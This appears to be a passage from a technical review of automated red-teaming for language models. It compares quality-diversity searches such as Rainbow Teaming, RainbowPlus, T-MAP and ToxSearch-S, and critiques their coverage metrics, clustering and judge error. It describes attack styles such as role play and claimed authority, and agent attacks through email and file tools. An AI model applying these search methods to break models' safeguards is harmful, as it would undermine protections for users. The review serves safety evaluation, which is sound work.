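Equal-sized samples allow a fair comparison of how varied two methods' failures are, but they do not show how many types each method found in total. Suppose there are 20 failure types. Method A finds 200 failures, each with a 90% chance of belonging to one of two common types and otherwise equally likely to belong to any of the other 18. Method B finds 40 failures, each equally likely to belong to any of the 20 types. In samples of 40, A covers about 28% of the types on average and B about 87%. All 200 of A's failures together cover about 70%.

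If the tester builds the suite from a random sample of the failures, equal samples give the right comparison. If the tester instead collects all the failures and keeps one of each type, the total matters more, and a search that finds many repetitive failures is at less of a disadvantage than it appears from the table.

The January study seems to have counted types among all the failures each method found, since it describes no equal sampling. On six safety models, STELLAR covered 86% of the types on average and random search covered 92%, although STELLAR's failure rate was more than twice as high. STELLAR therefore missed some types by concentrating on the easiest failures, even when all its failures were counted. There is no corresponding figure for STELLAR-D, which might well have covered more types than random search by this measure because it found more failures.

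In January, Sorokin and colleagues also argued that STELLAR covers the most types on models that are harder to break, because it led random search by 98% to 96% on GPT-5-Chat. The September results suggest the opposite. Random search had its largest leads over STELLAR on GPT-OSS-120B (29 points) and GPT-4o (18 points), and it led by 10 points on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Random search found the fewest failures on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The counting methods differ, so the two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other, but the January claim was based on a two-point difference on one model.

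### What the failure types represent

STELLAR-D rewards prompts for embedding distance, and the evaluation counts failure types by grouping prompts and responses by their embeddings. The gain in coverage therefore shows that the search spread out its failures in a space similar to the one it was optimising, but is weaker evidence that it found more causes of failure.

The clusters may largely reflect topic. If so, random search has an advantage on the safety tests, because it picks the category of harm at random and so covers the categories evenly from the start. That result would still be useful to a tester who wants to cover categories of harm, but less so to one looking for different weaknesses in the model, since the same weakness, such as complying when a user claims authority, may appear in every category.

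The judge's mistakes can also inflate apparent variety. GPT-4o-mini, which decided what counted as a failure, scored an F1 of 0.79 on 1,000 labelled responses, where 1 would mean no missed failures and no false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses, about nine of the 21 failures that random search found in 900 tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be false, compared with about the same number of STELLAR's 91. False alarms are likely to be scattered across topics, so they would inflate random search's apparent variety most on the models that fail least. Human review of the failures from those models would show how much this matters.

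For BMW's navigation system, Sorokin and colleagues also grouped failures using only the system's answers. They inspected samples from each group and identified nine types of failure, which a BMW expert with seven years' experience confirmed as realistic. The expert had never seen two of them in earlier testing: answers that exposed internal technical details, and garbled words that the system took for part of a place name.

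STELLAR found between 48% and 91% of the failures of each of the nine types. The simpler methods together found the rest, so they also covered all nine types. STELLAR's guided search produced more examples but no new types of failure, at least at this level of detail.

Two of the nine failure types were failed calls to the system's server and empty answers, and many unrelated requests could trigger either. Grouping failures by prompt would scatter each type over many clusters and count one technical problem as several, while grouping by answer keeps each type together.

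Similar text can also lead to the opposite mistake, counting different faults as one. For BMW's car system, Sorokin and colleagues had a language model summarise each failure, clustered the results and asked the expert to merge related clusters, which left six types. In two of their examples, the assistant gives the same response, saying it has closed the windows and switched off the headlights. In one, it did change both, although the user had mentioned neither. In the other, the user had complained about the headlights, but they stayed on. The first fault is an unrequested action and the second is a false confirmation. Only the recorded state of the car distinguishes them, but the main count of failure types used only the prompt and the response.

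Safety tests of a model that only produces text cannot check for faults by inspecting a physical system such as a car. Researchers could come closer to planted faults by training a model to fail on a secret list of triggers and counting how many triggers each search finds. They could also use the retraining test from the image classifier experiments. If training a model to refuse in one failure case also stops a second failure, the two probably come from the same weakness, however different their wording is. Either check could show whether the additional 8 to 10 points of coverage correspond to additional weaknesses.

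## Red-team experiments with cells fixed in advance

Sorokin and colleagues identified failure types by clustering the results after their searches ended, but a developer can define the types beforehand. Several red-team searches divide the possible prompts into cells, usually one for each combination of a harm and a means of attack, and try to find a successful prompt for every cell. These searches need no niche radius, but the variety of the prompts they find depends on how well the developer chose the cells.

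### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011, is an early relative of these methods. It ignores fitness and selects candidates whose behaviour, such as where a simulated robot ends up, is on average far from that of their nearest neighbours in the population and in an archive of earlier finds. This can work when the route to a good solution leads through candidates that score badly. In a prompt search, however, it would keep collecting strange prompts that the target model handles safely.

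Quality-diversity search brings fitness back. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015, does this with a grid:

1. Choose descriptors, which are features on which candidates should differ, and divide each into categories or ranges. Every combination is a cell.
2. Place some starting candidates in the grid.
3. Pick a stored candidate at random and vary it.
4. Score the new candidate and find its cell.
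5. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the candidate already there. Otherwise discard it, and return to step 3.

For the restaurant assistant, a tester might choose the secret and the means of attack as descriptors. Three secrets (the soup recipe, guests' orders and the staff rota) and three means (plain question, claimed authority and fiction) give nine cells. Suppose a bedtime story draws out the recipe with a severity of 0.7. A second such story that scores 0.75 replaces it, and the program discards a third that scores 0.65. A plain question about the rota scores only 0.5, but the program keeps it because it falls in a different cell.

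Fitness sharing would leave several of the stories in the population. Clearing would keep one per niche, as MAP-Elites does, but clearing's niches move with the scores, while MAP-Elites fixes its borders before the search begins. MAP-Elites also keeps mild failures that a Pareto front would drop. In a grid, the earlier prompt R about the staff rota would not have competed with the prompts about other secrets that dominated it.

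Fixed borders between cells also cause errors. The method keeps two nearly identical prompts if a border separates them, but keeps at most one of two unrelated failures if they fall in the same cell.

### Coverage and the quality-diversity score

Researchers usually summarise an archive with two numbers. If B is the set of all cells, R the set of filled ones and f(x_c) the fitness of the prompt in cell c, then

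$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|R|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{QD-score} = \sum_{c \in R} f(x_c)$$

If an archive fills four of the nine restaurant cells with prompts that each score 0.7, its coverage is 44% and its quality-diversity score is 2.8. A second archive that fills seven cells with prompts that each score 0.4 has the same quality-diversity score but 78% coverage. If the tester counts only responses above 0.5 as failures, the second archive contains no failures. Coverage therefore needs a definition of a filled cell, and some studies count a cell as filled even if the target model refuses the prompt in it.

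### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) describe *Rainbow Teaming* as the first work to use quality-diversity search for attacks on language models. Their grid crosses ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, so it holds up to 100 prompts.

The program first chooses a cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model then rewrites a stored prompt from elsewhere in the grid, once to fit the cell's risk category and once to fit its attack style. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original's. Otherwise, a second language model compares the target's responses to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, several times and in both orders. The cell then holds whichever prompt drew the more harmful response.

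Choosing the cell first means that no classifier is needed to sort the prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues count this as an advantage because classifiers make mistakes. But a prompt's label then records only the instruction the rewriting model received, even if the prompt doesn't fit it.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archive successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, averaged over three runs. At the paper's batch sizes, each run produced between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates for the archive's 100 places.

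Two simpler versions did worse. One wrote every prompt from scratch, and the other rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Moving a successful prompt into a new cell therefore helps make the method effective, but it can also spread one attack across the grid.

A full archive for one model may be nearly useless for another. Of the prompts that Samvelyan and colleagues evolved against Mistral 7B, 96% worked on that model and 1% on Llama 2-chat 7B. Across all pairs of models, prompts succeeded about half as often on a new target as on the original.

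Samvelyan and colleagues also tested Rainbow Teaming on 100 specific harmful behaviours from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified 66 of the 1,000 prompts as successful, and these covered 41 behaviours. PAIR, a method that refines a prompt over repeated attempts, had 14 successes on 11 behaviours from 2,000 prompts when it used the same rewriting model. Rainbow Teaming still did better under the benchmark's own classifier, but with only eight successful prompts on seven behaviours, compared with one prompt for PAIR.

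### Fine-tuning on the archives

If an archive exposes real weaknesses, training on it should repair them. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 15 archives with 1,500 prompts in total. They fine-tuned the model to refuse the prompts from 12 archives and tested it on the 300 prompts in the other three. The attack success rate on these held-out prompts, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to zero, and the model's scores on two tests of general ability dropped by less than one percentage point.

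The fall to 0.3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because each held-out prompt had about twelve counterparts in the training data that the same program had written for the same cell and the same model. Training had blocked the attacks in the earlier archives, but when Samvelyan and colleagues ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, the success rate rose to 39%, with working prompts for about 39 of the 100 cells.

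### Several prompts in each cell

Samvelyan and colleagues note that the size of the grid limits how many prompts a run can return, and they suggest storing several per cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) does this. In each round, it generates up to 20 candidate prompts for one cell, and a small Llama Guard model estimates the probability that the response to each is unsafe. It adds every candidate that scores above 0.6 to the cell and never removes any.

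After 1,000 rounds, RainbowPlus had stored an average of 6,370 to 10,418 prompts, depending on which of four target models it attacked, while Rainbow Teaming had stored 100. To compare success rates, Dang and colleagues took the highest-scoring prompt from each cell. On Ministral 8B, with starting prompts from one of six datasets, 95.6% of these prompts succeeded, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming. On Gemma 2 9B, with another dataset, 89.0% succeeded, compared with 2.8% for Rainbow Teaming.

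The baseline, Rainbow Teaming, did much worse here than in Samvelyan and colleagues' original experiments. Dang and colleagues used a rewriting model with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and ran half as many iterations on different targets. Part of the gap may therefore come from a weak version of Rainbow Teaming.

Dang and colleagues also report about the same diversity for both methods on most models, with a score near 0.84. They calculated the score from single words and used only one prompt per cell, because comparing thousands of prompts would have taken too much computation. The score therefore does not cover the other 10,000 or so prompts. The program filters each batch of candidates for similar wording, but its update rule does not compare new prompts with those already stored. The roughly 100 prompts in a cell could therefore all be rewordings of one attack that arrived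 in different rounds.

RainbowPlus also beat nine other attack methods on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Its average success rate over twelve models was 81.1%, compared with 77.2% for the best alternative, AutoDAN-Turbo, and it took 1.45 hours, compared with AutoDAN-Turbo's 13.5. Nearly all the lead in success rate comes from Llama 2 7B. Without that model, the averages are 81.3% and 80.9%, so its speed advantage is more convincing.

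### Grids for agents and for attack strategies

An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or running code. *T-MAP* (2026) searches for prompts that make an agent carry out a harmful task, which is a stricter test than getting it to write harmful text. Its grid crosses eight risk categories with eight attack styles, giving 64 cells. A judge grades each attempt as refused, failed with an error, partly completed or fully realised.

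In T-MAP, a language model analyses why the parent prompt worked and why the current prompt in the target cell failed before rewriting a prompt. T-MAP also records which tool calls tend to succeed after which others and gives this record to the rewriting model. In five environments, including Gmail, Slack and a file system, each search tried 300 prompts against an agent running on GPT-5-mini. On average, 57.8% of T-MAP's cells ended with a fully realised attack, compared with 32.5% for ordinary evolution in the style of Rainbow Teaming and 1.9% for a single attempt per cell. T-MAP also did best of three methods on nine target models in the code environment, although recent Claude models refused relatively often.

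In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) replaces the text of a prompt with a short description that the program can mutate, made up of an attack strategy, an encoding and a persona. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. With a population of 30 over 30 generations, the search filled 36 cells, or 16.7%.

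This figure may be low because most of the 216 combinations cannot occur, rather than because the search missed most attacks. That would be the case if prompts within each of the 36 pairs of strategy and encoding were nearly the same length. The number of filled cells had stopped growing by about generation 20, which fits this explanation.

To avoid handling harmful content, Mitra used the same generic placeholder in every run instead of a specific harmful request. The archive can therefore show that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash have different weak points, but its prompts do not cover different harms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous responses to every strategy, and each response scored 0.4. Because every cell had the same score, the scores could not guide the search. Mitra does not claim that a larger search would also fail.

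### Training attackers for diversity

Other methods train a language model to write attacks instead of evolving the prompts themselves. Tava's experiments showed that such an attacker becomes repetitive when reinforcement learning rewards only success. In 2024, Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues tried to prevent this with curiosity-driven red teaming, which also rewards new wording and embeddings that differ, on average, from those of all earlier attacks.

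In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that the embedding reward loses its effect as the history grows. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and finds one whose average cosine similarity to them is 0.1. After it repeats that prompt 100 times, the average is (10,000 × 0.1 + 100 × 1)/10,100 = 0.109. The 100 copies barely reduce the attacker's reward, so it can keep repeating an outlier.

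Their remedy is to compare a new attack x with only its k nearest neighbours in the history, N_k(x):

$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \cos(e_x, e_{x'})$$

With k = 10, ten copies are enough to raise the average similarity to 1, which reduces the reward to its minimum. The reward resembles the rule in novelty search, which also uses only nearest neighbours, but it still depends on embeddings and has their weaknesses.

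Zhao and colleagues also stop rewarding severity beyond a threshold. They see little reason to prefer a response with a harm score of 0.96 to one with 0.83, especially as the scores come from an imperfect classifier. The weight on harm rises during training while attacks fall short of the threshold and drops once they meet it, so training can then favor variety. This resembles the minimum severity proposed earlier for prompt searches, except that the threshold applies to the average score across attacks. An attacker could therefore meet a threshold of 0.5 with one attack that scores 1 and another that scores 0.

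Zhao and colleagues compared their method with curiosity-driven red teaming, using three runs per method. They report that their method produced more diverse attacks at several levels of attack success, and that models trained on those attacks were safer. They argue that trained attackers also need less human input than Rainbow Teaming, which relies on hand-written instructions and expert-chosen categories. They also say that Rainbow Teaming needs human-written attacks to start from, but the main safety experiments in the current version of *Rainbow Teaming* generate their starting prompts from scratch.

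Seanie Lee and colleagues (2025) use a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to train an attacker that samples prompts with probability proportional to their reward. An attacker that maximises reward would concentrate on the best prompt, while this one should also produce the others. Proportional sampling does not balance failure types, however, because a type with many possible wordings gets more of the sample. In the earlier ten-prompt example, it would draw one of the nine paraphrases 93% of the time, as proportionate selection does without fitness sharing. Zhao and colleagues add that the method starts from 3,003 hand-collected attacks and gives the attacker no incentive to find kinds of attack that the collection lacks.

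### Trained attackers with a grid

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang and colleagues combine trained attackers with fixed cells. Their 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles give 154 cells, and their attackers are four copies of the small language model GPT-2, trained to specialise in different styles. During training, the program selects a cell and instructs an attacker to write a prompt that fits it. The reward is the product of the harm score, the probability that the response belongs to the requested category, and the probability that the prompt has the requested style. An attack with a harm score of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 receives a reward of 0.36. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles, giving each attacker those it produces most often.

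The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column divides the quality-diversity score by the number of filled cells.

| Method | Coverage | QD-score | Average score per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning on harm | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with cell labels | 75% | 64.0 | 0.55 |
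| Specialised attackers | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

The specialised attackers score higher on quality-diversity because they cover more cells, not because their prompts are more harmful on average than the GFlowNet's. Much of this coverage comes from telling the attacker which cell to target. Even an attacker that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, covered slightly more cells than the GFlowNet on all three main target models.

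The comparison favours the specialised attackers, because the evaluation counts the same categories that their training rewards, while the GFlowNet was trained without those labels. Wang and colleagues partly checked for this bias by having a different language model, Qwen3.6-35B, relabel the attack styles. The quality-diversity score fell from 102.2 to 96.2 for their method and from 80.2 to 71.7 for the GFlowNet, so the lead does not depend on one style judge, though it may still depend on the list of styles.

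Rainbow Teaming's 40% coverage also contrasts with its original experiments, where it filled the grids. The original program assigned labels in advance, while Wang and colleagues classified the finished prompts. The starting prompts, target and categories also differed, so the comparison cannot show how many of the original labels were wrong, but it does show that a search can look far less complete when someone else classifies its prompts.

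### When a full grid contains one failure

A search could fill 58 of 64 cells (91% coverage) with rewordings of a single template. Every prompt may then work for the same reason, such as the model's tendency to comply when the user claims authority. If so, fixing that one weakness would stop every prompt in the archive from working.

The 58 prompts would also add little to an estimate of a failure rate. If their results have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect makes them equivalent to 58/(1 + 57 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent items. At a correlation of 0.3, close to the values measured for other kinds of test, they are equivalent to 3.2 independent items.

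Samvelyan and colleagues recognised this risk and tested a partial remedy, the filter that rejects rewritten prompts too similar to their parents. Without the filter, the archive's success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU, which measures shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79, and the texts became about twice as compressible. Coverage could not show this difference, because the archive held 100 prompts either way. The filter compares only wording, and only between parent and child, so two children of the same parent can both pass and still match each other.

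*T-MAP* likewise warns that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, since an attacker could apply many styles to one sequence of tool calls. It therefore also counts the distinct sequences among realised attacks. T-MAP averaged 21.8 per environment, compared with 12.8 for ordinary evolution. But T-MAP realised attacks in 57.8% of its 64 cells, or about 37, so at least 15 repeated a sequence that another attack had used. For ordinary evolution, at least 8 of 21 did. T-MAP found more distinct sequences mainly because it succeeded more often, and a similar share of its attacks were repeats.

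Distinct sequences are still better evidence of variety than filled cells, because they record what the agent did. But counting them is not the same as counting weaknesses. An unnecessary extra search creates a new sequence without a new failure, and two different failures, such as sending a threat and leaking a password, could produce the same sequence if both use the same call to an email tool.

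Near-copies in different cells can also be useful because, as Samvelyan and colleagues point out, they reveal a weakness that does not depend on the category. If a template works for fraud but not for weapons, the developer learns how far the weakness extends. However, reporting the near-copies as 58 separate weaknesses would be a mistake.

The retraining test suggested earlier could separate the two cases if the developer trained the model on one attack style and tested it on the others. The developer would also have to check that the model still answers harmless requests in those other styles. The split between whole archives in *Rainbow Teaming* cannot separate the two cases, because every cell appeared in both the training and the test data.

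### Missing and unequal categories

Coverage is a percentage of the developer's own list, so failures outside the list do not lower it. The ten risk categories in *Rainbow Teaming* do not include privacy, defamation or elections, which are all among Wang and colleagues' fourteen. A search could fill every cell of the *Rainbow Teaming* grid without finding a prompt that makes an assistant reveal what a guest ordered. If it did find one, it would have to store it under another category, where a more harmful prompt could replace it.

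Cells can also differ greatly in the range of harms they cover. Wang and colleagues put fraud, drugs, illegal weapons and hacking in a single category for non-violent crimes, while Samvelyan and colleagues give each its own row. The two grids share ten attack styles and keep one prompt per cell, so those four rows hold 40 prompts, of which at most ten could stay in Wang and colleagues' single row. A developer can therefore change the number of tests for a harm by splitting or merging categories, without any change in the target model.

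Keeping several prompts per cell, as RainbowPlus does, gives broad categories more room but also allows copies. Mitra's grid has the reverse problem if many of its cells are impossible to fill. An empty cell may mean that the model is safe, that the search failed or that the combination makes no sense, and all three lower coverage equally.

The researchers mostly accept these criticisms. Samvelyan and colleagues list fixed categories as a limitation and propose that future searches discover them automatically, and Dang and colleagues say much the same. Wang and colleagues reply that their method works with any set of categories, though they leave a systematic test of different sets to future work. A developer can therefore replace a poor set, but Wang and colleagues do not explain how to recognise one.

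### Judge error in a grid

Like deterministic crowding, a grid favors candidates that the judge wrongly scores as successful, and a larger search is likely to produce more of them. Rainbow Teaming generates at least 320 candidates per cell on average, and T-MAP generates fewer than five. If a judge mistook 1% of safe responses for successful attacks, independently each time, a cell would have a 96% chance of at least one false success after 320 safe responses and a 5% chance after five. Repeated comparisons like those in Rainbow Teaming lower the risk only if the judge does not make the same mistake each time.

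Samvelyan and colleagues observed this kind of selection when they used Llama Guard's score to choose which prompts to keep. The success rate rose when measured with Llama Guard but fell when measured with GPT-4. RainbowPlus selects prompts in the same way and measures success with a larger model from the Llama Guard family, so its success rates may include some of the same error.

Human checks of the automatic judges give mixed results. Four of the *Rainbow Teaming* researchers labelled 100 responses and agreed with GPT-4 on 81% and with Llama Guard on 78%, close to the 83% agreement among themselves. In an experiment on cyberattacks, the automatic judge accepted every prompt in grids for four target models, while a human expert accepted between 80% and 94%, so up to 20 of the 100 cells counted as successes were false. For T-MAP, human grades on 96 attempts had a rank correlation of 0.83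 with the judge's.

Mitra used a much simpler judge, which looks for refusal phrases such as an apology or a statement that the model cannot help. It misclassified an estimated 12% of a sample of 50 responses, or about six. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 24%. Most of the errors were ambiguous answers that the judge scored as refusals, which can keep a partly successful prompt out of the archive. Mitra found no refusals scored as compliance, but an answer without a refusal phrase is not necessarily harmful. For example, a model may misread an encoded request and reply with nonsense.

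Relabelling with a second model checks only the judgements that the second model repeats. Wang and colleagues relabelled attack styles this way but kept the original harm scores, which came from the same Llama Guard model that had rewarded the attackers during training. If the attackers had learned to produce responses that Llama Guard wrongly calls unsafe, the second evaluation would have counted those responses as unsafe again.

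## Red-team experiments with species formed during the search

A grid has no cell for a failure that its designer did not foresee. A search can instead group nearby prompts as it finds them and treat each group as a species, which serves as a niche. A prompt unlike all the others can then start a new species. The developer no longer has to list categories, but still has to choose a distance measure, a threshold and a grouping rule. In experiments so far, these choices have had a clearer effect on how the search groups prompts than on how much harm it finds.

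### ToxSearch and its elite prompts

In *ToxSearch*, Shelar and Desell describe a search without species, which they later used as the baseline for their experiments with species. The search runs the evolutionary loop described earlier, with Perspective's toxicity score as fitness, and rewrites prompts using twelve operators, such as replacing a word with its antonym or translating the prompt into Hindi and back.

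Early versions with a fixed population size quickly converged on a single topic and failed to find toxic responses. Shelar and Desell therefore let the population grow and classed every prompt that scored at least 70% of the best score as elite. This keeps weaker topics in the population, but it does not stop paraphrases of one prompt from accumulating. If the best prompt scores 0.50, 99 paraphrases that score 0.45 and one unrelated prompt that scores 0.36 are all elite, and the unrelated prompt has only a 1% chance of being picked at random from those 100.

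### How ToxSearch-S forms species

ToxSearch-S adds species to this search. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, give the fullest account of how it works. It measures the distance between two prompts as

$$d(p,q) = 0.7\,d_E(p,q) + 0.3\,d_R(p,q)$$

Here d_E is the embedding distance between the prompts and d_R is the distance between their response profiles. A profile consists of eight Perspective scores, including toxicity, insult and threat.

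The leader of a species is its highest-scoring member. After each batch of new prompts, the program updates the species as follows:

1. Take the new prompts in order of fitness. Add each one to the species with the nearest leader if that leader is less than 0.25 away, and make it the new leader if it scores higher.
2. Put all other new prompts in a reserve pool. If at least five prompts in the pool form a group around a leader by the same rule, make them a species.
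3. Merge any two species whose leaders are less than 0.25 apart.
4. Keep the 25 fittest members of each species and archive the rest. Return members that are now too far from their leader to the reserve pool.
5. Freeze a species if it has supplied parents for seven generations without improving its best score. A frozen species supplies no more parents while other sources remain.

The program normally takes both parents from the same species. If it picks that species at random, a species of 25 paraphrases gets no more offspring than a species of five. The fittest prompt defines the niche, as in clearing, but a species can keep 24 other prompts that resemble it. A developer who wants a non-redundant suite should therefore take only the fittest prompt from each species.

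The response scores add little to the distance at the start of a search. Among 100 starting prompts, the median embedding distance was 0.434 and the median response distance was 0.022. After weighting, these contribute about 0.304 and 0.007, so responses account for roughly 2% of a typical distance. The response scores may matter more later in the search, when some responses are toxic and others are not.

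Shelar and Desell chose the weights by grouping the same 100 prompts with different settings. Using embeddings alone produced no species, while weights of 0.7 on embeddings and 0.3 on response scores produced seven. They attribute the difference partly to response scores separating near-duplicate prompts. A simpler explanation is that lowering the weight on embeddings shrinks nearly every distance, which makes the threshold easier to meet. With embeddings alone, a prompt needs a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the leader to join a species. With an embedding weight of 0.7 and identical response profiles, 0.29 is enough. Prompts with a similarity that low may share little more than a broad topic.

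### Trimming the reserve pool with NSGA-II

The reserve pool holds up to 500 prompts. When it overflows, NSGA-II selects which to keep by maximising both toxicity and mean distance from the current species leaders.

This rule does not compare the reserve prompts with one another, so two paraphrases of an unusual prompt can both survive, as prompt C and its paraphrase could on the Pareto front. The mean distance can also favour a prompt that nearly repeats an existing species. With 20 species, for example, a prompt that is 0.26 from the nearest leader and 0.45 from each of the other 19 has a mean distance of 0.44, while a prompt that is 0.40 from every leader has a mean of 0.40. The rule ranks the first as more novel, although it only just missed joining a species. Using the distance to the nearest leader would reverse the ranking.

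Trimming may have had little effect on the published results. In a run of 1,000 evaluations, the pool can exceed 500 only if more than half of the prompts end up outside any species.

### The first comparison, January 2026

Shelar first compared ToxSearch-S with ToxSearch in five runs of 50 generations each. Both methods attacked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The highest toxicity score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the ten most toxic prompts had median scores of 0.66 and 0.45. Below these top prompts, the methods hardly differed, with 95th percentiles of 0.30 and 0.31.

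Each peak is the maximum over five runs, so a single lucky run could account for the difference. The baseline's peak was also lower than in ten earlier runs, where Shelar and Desell obtained scores of up to 0.60 with ToxSearch on a heavily compressed copy of the same model. The January paper also gives an absolute maximum of 1.0 for ToxSearch-S, which does not fit its peak of 0.73. In the version published in July, Shelar calls the results preliminary.

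To compare variety, Shelar ran a topic model, a program that sorts texts into topics, on the prompts from both methods. ToxSearch-S covered more topics and had a higher effective number of topics, a measure that gives less weight to rare topics. However, the topic model used MiniLM embeddings, and the distance used to form the species was also based mostly on embeddings. The topic count therefore has the same weakness as the failure-type coverage reported for STELLAR-D. A method can also cover more topics just by retaining more prompts, and Shelar reports no correction for this.

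Each run produced between 12 and 28 species. The average distance between species was 1.93 times the average distance within them. This shows that the grouping worked as designed, but it is weak evidence that the species represent different failures, because the program grouped prompts by distance in the first place.

### The June comparison with RainbowPlus

The advantage in peak toxicity did not recur in June, when Shelar and Desell gave each method seven runs of 1,000 evaluations. They also included RainbowPlus, which stores several prompts in each cell of a fixed grid. The table compares ToxSearch-S with the other two methods. The p-values account for testing three pairs of methods, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

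| Measure | Compared with ToxSearch | Compared with RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|
| Peak toxicity | lower, p = 0.19 | lower, p = 0.17 |
| Best toxicity so far, summed over the run | lower, p = 0.035 | lower, p = 0.033 |
| Embedding spread of the top 50 prompts | higher, p = 0.13 | lower, p = 0.002 |
| Clusters among the top 50 prompts | more, p = 0.14 | more, p = 0.046 |

Seven runs of each system are too few to show that the peaks are equal, and the effect size Shelar and Desell report implies that the ToxSearch run beat the ToxSearch-S run in about 38 of the 49 pairs, the opposite of the January result. ToxSearch-S also made slower progress. Shelar and Desell describe its lower curve as a sign of less search pressure, which doesn't help a tester who has a limited number of queries to find toxic responses.

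Every RainbowPlus run had a greater embedding spread than any run of the other two methods. ToxSearch-S had the most clusters. Shelar and Desell conclude that RainbowPlus covers a wide area, while ToxSearch-S finds many separate groups of toxic prompts.

The cluster count is a misleading measure of redundancy in a suite because the program counted a cluster only where at least three prompts lay close together. Fifty prompts made up of ten sets of five paraphrases would form ten clusters, while fifty unrelated prompts would form none. A higher count can therefore mean more groups of near-copies, and RainbowPlus's wide spread and few clusters may indicate less redundancy.

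MiniLM embeddings were again used both to form the species and to measure spread and clusters. This should have favoured ToxSearch-S, so its smaller spread is fairly convincing evidence that its best prompts were less varied in wording and topic than RainbowPlus's. Its larger number of clusters is harder to interpret, because the program deliberately maintained groups in nearly the same space.

Comparing ToxSearch-S with plain ToxSearch is a better test of whether species help than comparing it with RainbowPlus, which differs in many other ways. Adding species did not significantly increase either measure of variety. Shelar and Desell suggest that 1,000 evaluations may be too few for species to mature, since ToxSearch-S makes small changes to prompts while RainbowPlus rewrites whole sentences. A longer run could test this explanation.

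### Leader-follower grouping and incremental DBSCAN

In November, Shelar and Desell studied how the distance measure and the grouping rule affect the species that form. They measured the distance between prompts using either MiniLM embeddings or non-entailment, which is small only when a language model judges that each prompt implies the other. The distance no longer included response scores.

They combined each distance with two grouping rules. One was the leader-follower rule from ToxSearch-S, in which a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to the species' leader. The new version needed only two prompts to form a species and used a distance threshold of 0.10. For embeddings, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.8, a much stricter threshold than in the earlier version.

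The other rule was an incremental form of DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. It has two settings: a radius, again 0.10, and a minimum number of prompts. It processes each new prompt as follows:

1. Find all stored prompts within the radius, and count the new prompt itself among them.
2. If the count reaches the minimum, mark the new prompt as a core prompt. Its arrival can also turn neighbours into core prompts.
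3. Put neighbouring core prompts in the same species. If the new core prompt connects two species, merge them.
4. Add a prompt that is not core to the species of a neighbouring core prompt. If it has no such neighbour, leave it unassigned.

DBSCAN doesn't require all the members of a species to resemble a leader or one another. Suppose five prompts lie on a line at 0, 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32, and the minimum is two. Each prompt is within 0.10 of the next, so DBSCAN puts all five in one species, although the outer two are 0.32 apart. If the middle prompt scores highest, leader-follower grouping puts only the middle three in a species.

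Prompts to the restaurant assistant could form such a chain, with a request for the soup recipe at one end, a request for table six's order at the other, and prompts that mix the two in between. DBSCAN would then treat two different harms as one species. A search that merges parent prompts is likely to produce some of these mixed prompts.

### Chains among 3,139 prompts

Shelar and Desell tested the four combinations on 3,139 different prompts from five preliminary runs. They identified each prompt's topic from the starting prompts it descended from and from its similarity to the starting prompts under another encoder, MPNet. They reviewed 1,492 conflicting or unclear cases by hand. They counted a prompt as off-topic if it did not fit the topic of its species.

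| Distance and grouping rule | Species | Unassigned prompts | Largest species, share of assigned prompts | Off-topic members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, leader-follower | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embeddings, DBSCAN | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Entailment, leader-follower | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Entailment, DBSCAN | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

With embeddings, 39 of the 2,358 prompts that DBSCAN assigned were off-topic, compared with 1,549 of 1,921 with entailment. The minimum was two prompts for embeddings and five for entailment, but this difference does not explain the result, because a higher minimum normally makes chains less likely.

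Entailment linked fewer pairs of prompts than embeddings did, with 0.26% of all pairs within the radius compared with 0.49%. But the entailment links connected 61% of all prompts into one group, compared with 11% for the embedding links. When Shelar and Desell raised the entailment radius to 0.30, which gave the two distances about the same number of links, the largest entailment species still held 96% of the assigned prompts.

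These chains come from the model's errors in judging mutual entailment. If A and B imply each other, and so do B and C, then A and C must as well, but the model's judgements sometimes break this rule. Shelar and Desell found a set of three prompts in which one pair was at least 0.85 apart, while the other two distances added up to no more than about 0.15. Only 0.34% of their checks found any violation of this general kind, but one false link is enough for DBSCAN to join two large groups of prompts.

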